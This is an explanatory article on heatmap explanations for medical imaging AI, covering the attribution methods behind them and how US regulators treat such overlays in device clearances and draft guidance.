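# Heatmap explanations in medical imaging AI: their role in device approval and clinical trust

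## What is a heatmap explanation and how is it computed?

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on a medical image that shows how much each part of the image contributed to the output of an AI system. Researchers also call it a saliency map. A typical heatmap on a chest radiograph shows a patch of red and yellow over part of a lung, beside the word "pneumonia" and a probability. An algorithm called an attribution method calculates each region's contribution, which determines its colour.

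The systems behind these overlays are mostly deep neural networks, which contain millions of learned numbers that a radiologist cannot interpret as reasons for an output. Heatmaps are the most common way of trying to explain these outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, cites a count of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, of which 179 included some method of explanation.

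### From radiograph to flag

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known image classifier of this kind, a 121-layer network trained on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. Software had extracted labels for up to 14 diseases per image from the radiologists' written reports. The network takes an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each disease. Its last layer produces a raw score for each disease, which can be any number, and a fixed S-shaped function converts that score to a probability between 0 and 1. A higher raw score always gives a higher probability. Below, "score" means the raw score.

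To turn a score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold, and the software flags the disease when the score exceeds it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network of the same design on the same collection and tuned one threshold per finding on images held back for tuning. At the training hospital, only 36 per cent of the resulting flags matched the reference label, though some of the mismatches are probably errors in the labels.

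Two measures describe how well such software works, and one can be high when the other is low. Sensitivity is the share of images with the disease that the software flags, so it depends on the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CheXNet's AUROC ranged from 0.73 for infiltration to 0.94 for emphysema, and was 0.77 for pneumonia. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their network on radiographs from Stanford, its AUROC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was still 0.83, but its sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008. The network still ranked the images well, but very few of those with oedema scored above the threshold.

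Both numbers describe the software alone. A reader study measures how the software affects clinicians' accuracy by having them read the same cases with and without it. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 images and reported a higher F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct) for the network, 0.435 against the radiologists' average of 0.387. The radiologists read the images without seeing CheXNet's output or heatmap, so the result doesn't show whether either one helps.

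### Class activation mapping

CheXNet produced its heatmaps with class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced for everyday photographs. CAM is the easiest attribution method to follow because it reuses numbers that the network has already computed.

A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of small learned filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps or channels. Each channel responds to a visual pattern the network learned in training, and a cell in the grid holds a high number if that pattern occurs in the corresponding part of the image. In the network of Chapagai and colleagues, a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells.

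To get from there to a score, the network averages each channel over all its cells, multiplies each average by a learned weight for the disease in question, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Write $A_k(i)$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $i$, $w_k$ for the weight of that channel, $b$ for the bias and $N$ for the number of cells. The score is then

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i).$$

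CAM takes the same channels and the same weights and leaves out the averaging, so that each cell keeps its own total:

$$M(i) = \sum_k w_k A_k(i).$$

Finally, the software stretches the small grid $M$ to the size of the radiograph (upsampling), converts the values to colours and lays the result over the image. With a 10 by 10 grid on a 320 by 320 pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth contours around a hot spot come from interpolation between cells and add no finer detail about the disease.

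A grid of two cells by two is small enough to work by hand. Suppose there are two channels. Channel one is 4 in the top left cell, channel two is 2 in the bottom right, and every other cell is 0. The weights are 1 and 3. Then

$$M = 1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right corner comes out hottest, even though the larger raw activation was in the top left, because channel two counts for three times as much. Now the score. The channel averages are 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the score minus its bias is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The cells of the map add up to 10, which is the number of cells, 4, times 2.5. This holds for any image and any network that ends in this way:

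$$\sum_i M(i) = N\,(z - b).$$

Zhou and colleagues had already noted a simpler form of the identity. They added up the cells, which others average, and set the bias to zero, so the values in their map sum exactly to the score.

Because of this identity, a heatmap is not a measurement independent of the score. Chapagai and colleagues describe it as a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence that the score already summarises. Suppose that channel two in the example responds to a metal marker on the film rather than to lung tissue. The score is still 2.5 above the bias, and the bottom right cell still appears hot. A reader who trusts a high score more because the map shows a hot spot has counted the same evidence twice.

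The map still contains information that the score lacks, namely where the evidence lies. For example, moving the 2 in channel two from the bottom right cell to the top right changes the map but not the score. Experiments are needed to show whether knowing the location helps anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The colours also don't usually show how large the values are, because display software rescales each map to its own range, so red means "highest in this image". A map with values of 0.4 and 0.6 would look the same as the one above, although it represents a tenth of the evidence.

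### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network that ends in averaging followed by a single layer of weights. Many networks do not, and Zhou and colleagues had to cut the final layers off several standard ones and retrain them, in most cases at a cost of one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. Their method replaces the learned weights with gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one number inside the network went up slightly, and standard software can compute it for any network of this type without retraining. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells of a channel to get that channel's weight, forms the weighted sum as before and sets negative cells to zero:

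$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(i)}, \qquad L(i) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i)\Big).$$

For a network that ends in averaging, the gradient is the same in every cell, $w_k/N$, and Grad-CAM equals the positive part of CAM divided by $N$. In the worked example, the channel weights become 1/4 and 3/4, and the map values are 1 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 6. After rescaling, the two pictures are identical. Chapagai and colleagues computed both versions on eight radiographs and, after correcting for the factor $N$, found a largest difference of about 0.000015 in a map that peaked at 31. For other architectures, the gradient gives only a linear approximation to the later layers, and the simple relation between the map's sum and the score no longer holds.

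Setting negative cells to zero makes the picture cleaner. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the share of objects their method failed to locate rose from 60 to 75 per cent without that step. But the step also hides evidence against the disease. If the example had a third channel, with a value of 3 in the top right cell and a weight of −2, that cell of the full map would be −6. The sum would fall from 10 to 4 and the score from 2.5 above the bias to 1 above it, but the Grad-CAM picture would not change.

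Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that the method's inventors used most, each map has only 14 by 14 cells, and the inventors report that the maps can miss thin objects such as bicycles. Grad-CAM has nevertheless become one of the most common ways to produce a heatmap in radiology.

### Other attribution methods

The remaining methods differ in what they vary and in how they divide the credit.

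**Input gradients** are the oldest of these methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel and plotted its size. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The method gives a full-resolution map from a single backward pass through the network, but because it discards the gradient's sign, it cannot distinguish pixels that support a disease finding from pixels that count against it.

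Plain gradients have a deeper fault, which motivated **integrated gradients**. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way:

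$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the toy case, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the credit is half the distance of 2, which gives the correct value of 1. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Usually 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough. The formula also gives zero credit to any pixel that matches the baseline, regardless of how that pixel affected the network's output. This matters especially in radiology because air is dark on a radiograph, so a black baseline biases the method against some of the regions most relevant to a collapsed lung.

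**Occlusion** covers part of an image and measures how the network's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball", an object elsewhere in the picture. Because occlusion directly measures the effect of removing part of the image, Selvaraju and colleagues used it as their reference for judging other heatmaps. It is slow because the network must run again for every position of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that when any method alters pixels, the score may drop either because the region mattered or because the network has not been trained on images altered in that way.

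**LIME** hides many regions of an image at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random combinations of them and record the network's output each time. They then fit a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each patch's coefficient is the credit it receives for the output. The method needs no access to the inside of the network. However, it can only explain an output by the presence or absence of patches, so it cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an example given in the paper. LIME would also fail to show that a radiograph classifier was responding to overall exposure.

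**SHAP** uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the output expected without any knowledge of the image and reveal the image's features one at a time. Each feature's share is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The shares and the starting value add up to the actual output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division has this property and also meets two further consistency conditions, and that LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy all three. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that, for images, the software has to estimate the shares from samples.

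There may be no answer to which of these divisions of credit is the true one. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it alone limits the result. The Shapley rule splits the credit equally, since neither input can raise the output without the other. The credits add up to the output under both methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". A heatmap therefore always reflects both the network and a convention for dividing credit. The convention makes a visible difference on real radiographs. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method concentrated its credit inside the chest. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM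 and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed with neither (0.06 to 0.45).

### Plausibility and fidelity

A heatmap can be good in two different senses. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert would point to. Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how well it reflects what the model computed. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but judging fidelity requires comparing the heatmap with the model's behaviour.

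*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* explains how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. If a classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's marker on the film, a heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful but implausible, and it is useful because it exposes what the model relied on. A heatmap that highlights the lesion when the model relied on something else is plausible but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on explanations for language software, argues that this combination may be the worst case, worse than an explanation that nobody finds convincing.

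Explanations vary in how faithful they are to the model. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which no one could read. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation has to match the model's behaviour for images close to the one being explained. CAM captures the arithmetic of the network's final step exactly but does not explain any of the earlier steps. It shows the cell where channel two was active, but not whether channel two responds to infected lung, a pacemaker or some texture with no name.

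### Heatmaps and detection marks

Many imaging products display boxes, outlines or points that are outputs in their own right, not explanations. A mammography or lung-nodule detector marks each suspected lesion because its developers trained it to, usually on images in which radiologists had drawn the lesions by hand. A heatmap accompanies a different kind of output, such as "pneumonia, 0.8", from a network that may never have received any information about location. Simonyan and colleagues stress that their maps need only a label for the whole image.

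A viewer cannot reliably tell a heatmap explanation from a detection mark by its appearance. Zhou and colleagues turned heatmaps into boxes by keeping the cells above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected patch. Allowed five guesses per photograph, their best version failed to name and locate the object in 37.1 per cent of cases, against 26.7 per cent for a related network trained on hand-drawn boxes. A detection mark can also look like a heatmap explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* uses a warm-coloured region on a chest CT, showing where an algorithm detected a nodule, as its everyday example of a saliency map. If the developers trained that algorithm to locate nodules, the region is a detection mark.

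A detection mark on healthy tissue is an error, but a heatmap that highlights healthy tissue may be correctly showing what drove the score, in which case the classifier is at fault. Evidence about one method also doesn't carry over to the other. A reader study in which radiologists found more cancers with the help of boxes from a trained detector doesn't support the use of Grad-CAM overlays, and a test in which Grad-CAM missed lesions isn't evidence against detectors. Much of the published evidence concerns only one of the two, and US device categories depend in part on whether the software may point to a location at all.

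### Three jobs for a heatmap

People have proposed heatmaps to help developers debug a model, regulators judge a device, and clinicians judge a single prediction. These purposes reflect a distinction Ribeiro and colleagues made between trust in a model, which someone needs before deploying it, and trust in a single prediction, which someone needs before acting on it.

Debugging is the least demanding use of heatmaps. A method can mislead quite often and still be useful, because a false lead only wastes some of the developer's time. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and it did less well on new pictures. Heatmaps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. The team then checked the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they balanced the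 set and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The heatmaps suggested the problem, and the count and the retraining confirmed it.

Regulators judge a finished product that someone else built, usually from accuracy figures, which can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples, but explanations of its predictions highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Explanations could in principle expose the same weakness in a medical device. A few attractive heatmaps chosen by the manufacturer would not be enough, however. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that instead picks a representative set of cases to inspect.

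Clinical use is the hardest case. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that eye specialists might use attributions to build trust in a network that grades diabetic eye disease and to settle borderline grades. For this to work, the heatmap must be informative about the individual patient at the time of the decision, with no later chance to investigate, and heatmaps for wrong predictions must look different from those for right ones. Early evidence for heatmaps as a guide to trust did not test for this difference. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from a stronger and a weaker network, and the workers tended to rate the stronger one as more reliable. The experiment used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it could not show whether heatmaps help people notice mistakes.

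## What part do heatmaps play in US device clearances?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical software may be sold, has no separate category for explanations. It classifies image-reading products by what they do for the clinician, and this determines whether a product may point to a location in the image. Since a heatmap points to a location, the FDA treats it much like a box around a suspected tumour, even if the developers added it to explain a score.

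### Routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes, as FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) summarises. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements specific to one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval. Nearly all AI for medical images falls into class II.

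Most class II products reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. A novel device with no predicate can take the De Novo route instead, and premarket approval is for higher-risk devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counts 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 723 of them for radiology. Of the 950, 924 went through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval.

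The De Novo grants are few, but they matter because each can create a new device type that later manufacturers can use. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of the FDA's list up to June 2026, found that a few of these grants had created the product codes used in a large share of later clearances.

### What each type of product may show

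Image-reading software comes in five types. Their abbreviations all start with CAD, for computer-aided (or computer-assisted) detection or diagnosis.

| Type and US regulation | What it shows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt), 21 CFR 892.2080 | A flag on the whole case, with no location | Accuracy of the software alone; effective triage |
| Detection (CADe), 892.2070 | Marks on suspected abnormalities | Improved accuracy of readers; accuracy of the software alone |
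| Diagnosis (CADx), 892.2060 | A score or category for a lesion | Improved accuracy of readers; accuracy of the software alone |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x), 892.2090 | Marks with scores or categories | Improved accuracy of readers; accuracy of the software alone, including location |
| Autonomous reading | A result without a clinician's reading | Accuracy of the software alone |

Detection devices are designed to show where suspected abnormalities are in an image. A recent example is DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, which finds and localises suspected abnormalities using a foundation model (a large model trained for general use and then adapted). The FDA cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

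A diagnosis device has the narrower task of characterising a lesion, typically one the clinician has already picked out. The eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the manufacturer to show that clinicians read images more accurately with the device and to report how the software performs alone.

The combined type has the most detailed rule on location. Section 892.2090, available on Innolitics' web page *Lunit INSIGHT DBT*, which republishes an FDA clearance file, again requires evidence that clinicians detect or diagnose better with the device. If the device shows locations, the manufacturer must also test how accurate they are. This test compares the device's marks with where the disease is, without examining what inside the network produced them.

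Autonomous software is the exception among the five types because no clinician reads the image before the software gives its result. The evidence therefore has to come from the software's own accuracy. By October 2023, autonomous software had only one use, screening for diabetic eye disease.

### Why triage devices have no heatmaps

The definition of a triage device does more than any other rule to keep heatmaps off the screen. Under section 892.2080, as published on the legal website FindLaw, such a device notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting for review. It may not mark, highlight or otherwise direct them to any part of the image. It also leaves every case in the reading queue, so each patient still gets the standard read. The manufacturer has to report the software's accuracy and show that triage is effective, for example that clinicians reach the flagged images sooner.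 The section does not require evidence that they read those images more accurately.

Suppose a company sells a triage product that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung, and customers ask why it flags particular cases. The company could compute a Grad-CAM map for each flagged image in a fraction of a second. But if the product displays the map over the X-ray, it highlights a location and no longer fits the definition of a triage device. The company would have to seek clearance as a detection or combined device, and would normally need a reader study. This applies whether the overlay comes from an attribution method or a trained detector. The rule covers only what the product displays, so engineers can still use heatmaps to debug the network.

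The restriction fits the evidence that triage manufacturers submit. A test of the software alone shows how often the flag is right, but not whether a coloured patch on one lung makes a radiologist overlook something in the other. But without a heatmap, a radiologist who opens a flagged case can't tell what triggered the flag, which might have been a metal marker on the film. A flag without a heatmap can also mislead, and the FDA has written to remind health care providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

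Triage is also the largest category. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 AI products in the five categories. Of those products, 59 per cent were for triage and 19 per cent for detection. The mix differs by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage devices, so none of them could show the radiologist where the bleed was. The 14 breast cancer products covered every type except autonomous reading.

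As a result, the largest group of the 104 products offered no explanation. Localisation was by far the most common form of explanation. Five products described a lesion in words such as "round", five gave measurements such as its size, and one displayed similar cases from its training data. No product used counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the output to flip. The localisation figure includes boxes as well as heatmaps, and it includes detection devices, whose marks are their main output. The number of products that explained a score with a heatmap therefore cannot be higher than this figure and could be far lower.

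### Two products from one company

Lunit, a South Korean company, sells some software that directs attention to parts of an image and some that does not. Its Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and for air around them that can collapse a lung (pneumothorax). The FDA cleared it in November 2021. According to the public summary, republished by Innolitics, the software outputs either "flag" or a blank for each finding, and Lunit states that the product is not meant to direct attention to parts of the image.

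The evidence is also modest and includes no reader study. Lunit ran the software on 1,708 chest X-rays from the United States and India and obtained an AUROC of 0.969 for effusion and 0.963 for pneumothorax. It also reported an average processing time of about 20 seconds per image and compared this with earlier products.

Lunit INSIGHT DBT, which the FDA cleared in November 2023, reads digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. It outlines each suspicious region, names the type of lesion and gives a score for the lesion and for the case. Lunit first tested the software alone on 2,202 exams and found an AUROC of 0.928. It then asked 15 US radiologists to read 258 exams, including 65 with cancer, both with and without the software. The radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.897 without the software to 0.915 with it, according to the summary republished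 by Innolitics. The estimated difference was 0.017, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.034 and a p-value of 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

The radiologists saw the whole display, so the study measured the combined effect of the outlines, lesion types and scores. Lunit would have needed a third condition, with scores but no outlines, to measure what the outlines contributed. The summary also doesn't report whether the marked regions drove the score for the case. The regulation doesn't require either test. The result is good evidence that this product helped these readers a little, but it isn't evidence that explanations help.

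### Clearances that mention a heatmap

Some public summaries use the word "heatmap". Three examples, all from Lunit, show how such a display passes review, but they are not evidence of how common heatmaps are in other manufacturers' products.

The earliest is Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which the FDA cleared in 2021 for ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. According to the summary republished in Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*, the software outputs marks "with visualized map such as heatmap", a score from 1 to 100 for each lesion and a score for each breast. The breast score is the highest lesion score from the two standard views, so a radiologist can tell which marked lesion produced it, but not what the network responded to within it.

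The predicate was Transpara, a ScreenPoint Medical product that outlines suspicious lesions. In its written comparison, Lunit discusses two differences, the scoring system and when the radiologist sees the output. It lists the change from outlines to a heatmap only in a table of technical characteristics. Lunit concluded that the technological differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA found the products substantially equivalent, so for this clearance a heatmap counted as another way of marking a lesion.

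Lunit's reader study for this product found a larger gain than the one for tomosynthesis. Twelve radiologists read 240 mammograms, and their AUROC rose from 0.754 unaided to 0.805 with the software (a difference of 0.051, confidence interval 0.027 to 0.075). With the software, they recalled about 6 percentage points more of the women with cancer for further tests, while recalls of women without cancer did not clearly change. Each radiologist read a case unaided, then reread it with the software's output and their own first answers in view. This matches the intended use, since radiologists are supposed to look at the output only after finishing their own read, but it means the gain includes any benefit of reading a case twice.

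In the same study, the software alone had an AUROC of 0.863 on the same 240 mammograms, higher than any of the radiologists reading unaided and higher than their average with its help. Software that accurate might well have improved the radiologists' readings through its scores alone, which makes it even harder to attribute their improvement to the heatmap.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared version 1.1.10 of the product, which has an updated AI model. The clearance documents from the FDA (2026) list four ways of marking suspicious areas: a colour heatmap, a single-colour map, a greyscale heatmap and a combined heatmap. Lunit reported tests of the software alone, on 2,412 mammograms, and no new reader study. This is a normal way to update a product, because a 510(k) submission can rely on equivalence to an earlier version. The published evidence from readers therefore concerns heatmaps produced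 by an older model.

Lunit did test where the new version's heatmaps pointed, using a measure called LROC. The area under the LROC curve is like AUROC, except that a higher score for the cancer case counts only if the software also puts the cancer in the right place. Write $s_+$ for the score of a random case with cancer and $s_-$ for that of a random case without. If both measures use the same scores, then

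$$\text{AUROC} - \text{LROC area} = P(s_+ > s_- \text{ and the location is wrong}).$$

Lunit's AUROC was 0.910. When it judged location by the overlap between the marked area and the radiologists' outline, the LROC area was 0.817. The difference of 0.093 means that in about 9 per cent of such pairs, the software ranked the cancer case higher but its marks failed the location test. When Lunit judged location by the map's maximum instead, the LROC area was 0.873 and such failures fell to about 4 per cent of pairs. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from the extent of the marked area more than its position.

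The third example is version 1.2 of the tomosynthesis product, which the FDA cleared in March 2026. Its summary (FDA, 2026) describes how Lunit scored the device's accuracy in locating cancers on 3,277 exams. Radiologists outlined each cancer, with access to pathology reports for those that had been biopsied. Lunit then calculated the intersection over union of that outline and the device's "heatmap region", but only where both lay in the same slice. Intersection over union is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and two equal squares that overlap by half score one third.

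Comparing a heatmap with what an expert would outline measures its plausibility, not its fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA staff, treats the two as separate criteria for heatmaps. None of the three Lunit summaries reports a test of fidelity.

These overlays may not be heatmap explanations. None of the summaries names an attribution method such as class activation mapping. The maps could come from such a method, or from a part of the network that Lunit trained to locate lesions. In the second case, they are detection marks shown in heatmap colours. The FDA could clear the products without publishing which method produced the maps, because the location test and the reader study apply in the same way to both.

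### What public summaries leave out

A more recent count, in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, covers many more manufacturers. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) retrieved 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025, searched them for terms related to trustworthy AI and analysed 519 in detail. Only 18 of the 519 disclosed an explanation method, most often a generic visualisation, a saliency map or a highlighted region, and five used the word "explainability". The yearly share never exceeded 5.5 per cent and was zero in 2023.

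The zero depends heavily on the definition. Lunit's tomosynthesis product, which outlines lesions, received clearance in November 2023, so the count evidently leaves out at least some detection marks that the tally of 104 products would have included as localisation. The search terms may matter too. Salih and colleagues list terms including "explainable" and "interpretable" but not "heatmap", although they also checked by hand some summaries that the search had missed. The figure of 18 is best read as the number of summaries in which a manufacturer visibly presented something as an explanation.

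The other manufacturers may have shown the FDA evidence that their public summaries leave out. These summaries are short extracts, usually a few pages long, from much larger submissions. The special controls for triage, diagnosis and combined devices all require a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations, and manufacturers rarely publish that much detail. Salih and colleagues caution that missing evidence may reflect incomplete reporting.

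Summaries often omit facts far more basic than how a heatmap works. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices listed up to 2023 and found that the summaries gave a sample size for only 47 per cent and participants' demographic details for 4.5 per cent. Some of the devices with no reported sample size may have had no clinical study, but the FDA is unlikely to have reviewed hundreds of tests without knowing how many cases they included.

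*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found a test with a human in the loop in the documents of only 56 out of 717 radiology devices, or 8 per cent. The figure is low partly because many products don't need such a test. Triage devices don't, and the most common product codes from 2016 onwards were for general imaging software outside the five categories. The figure therefore doesn't show that manufacturers of detection devices routinely skipped their reader studies.

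The public record shows which heatmap displays the FDA has allowed and which tests the regulations require, but not how many manufacturers have privately checked that their heatmaps reflect the model, or what FDA reviewers asked about them.

### The attempt to exempt radiology AI from review

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for many of these products. Its petition covered triage, detection, diagnosis and combined devices. According to the FDA's request for comments, a manufacturer with one clearance of the relevant kind could have launched further products without a new submission. One clearance for a detection, diagnosis or combined device would have covered all three types, but triage devices would have needed their own. In exchange, the manufacturer would have had to provide training, be open about the product and monitor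 it after launch. The special controls would have stayed in force.

The FDA denied the exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Its concerns included the devices' variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after launch (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

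When the FDA considers exempting a device type from 510(k) review, it asks whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe, for example by visual examination, before it caused harm. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA disagreed, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, because nobody may know whether a patient has the disease before a wrong output leads to a wrong diagnosis. In screening mammography, a physician often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA was writing about the software's output in general, but the argument applies equally to heatmaps. An overlay on a suspicious patch of breast tissue shows the radiologist where to look, but the tissue may look just as suspicious whether or not it is cancer.

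The FDA's other reasons concerned the manufacturers. It wrote that one clearance does not show that a company is proficient in the processes a different product would need. For one product code, the agency had put every 510(k) submission over several years on hold, each partly because of problems with performance testing methods or results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA also rejected the idea that experience with one type of device carries over to another, since testing software that finds lesions requires different methods from testing software that scores lesions the user has found. As an alternative, it pointed to predetermined change control plans, in which the agency agrees in advance to specified future updates.

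Harrison.ai drew a different lesson from the holds, arguing in its reply to the refusal, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA should reconsider its standards of evidence. The company supports a proposal from the public comments to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence instead of reader studies, which it calls costly and often unlike clinical practice. It argues that clinicians routinely verify the AI's recommendations, but that assumes much of what a reader study is meant to test. Without one, a manufacturer could show that its heatmap usually covers the lesion, but not how radiologists respond when it covers healthy tissue.

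## What do regulators ask a manufacturer to prove about an explanation?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires image-reading software to show a heatmap. Manufacturers that add one are subject to various rules and guidance documents, many of them non-binding, on how software should inform its users. These mostly concern whether the intended user will understand what the software displays. A research paper by FDA staff, which is not binding, gives the clearest account of how to test whether an explanation reflects what the model computed.

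### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's most direct statement on explanations is one paragraph in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance dated 7 January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. The FDA acknowledges that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. But it warns that tools that are not well designed and validated for their target users could "significantly mislead users", and it asks manufacturers to validate them "through appropriate testing".

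The paragraph doesn't define appropriate testing, but elsewhere the draft defines validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use. What a manufacturer has to show about a heatmap therefore depends on its stated purpose. A test of plausibility would be reasonable if the heatmap is meant to direct a radiologist to suspicious tissue, but the manufacturer would need a test of fidelity if it is meant to show why the software gave its score.

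In a second appendix, on usability, FDA concedes that it may be impossible to explain a deep network well enough for users to understand fully why it made a recommendation, even with all its inputs and weights available. Users may then be unable to check the recommendation themselves. FDA expects more difficulty when users have little training in reading model outputs, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism and when it changes through updates. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Such a study could reveal that a radiologist takes red to mean "probably cancer" when it only means "highest in this image", but it could not show whether the red area drove the score.

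The draft also counts users' confidence in the output and their willingness to use a device as benefits, though neither is evidence of accuracy. It says appropriate transparency information has more than doubled willingness to use a device. A heatmap that raised confidence equally for right and wrong outputs would do well on both measures while giving false assurance.

Heatmaps are named only as an example of a display that users can switch on and off. For any such setting, the submission should describe who can change it, whether the choice applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network, how users can tell what has been selected, and how the setting might affect their decisions. The last item matters because a reader study run with the heatmap on is weak evidence of how readers will perform in a hospital network whose administrator has turned it off.

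The draft would add less to the public record. Its list of items for the public summary includes the class of model, the training and validation data and the statistical confidence of predictions, but no explanation method and no test of one. Even if manufacturers followed the whole list, most summaries could still lack information about explanations, as Salih and colleagues found.

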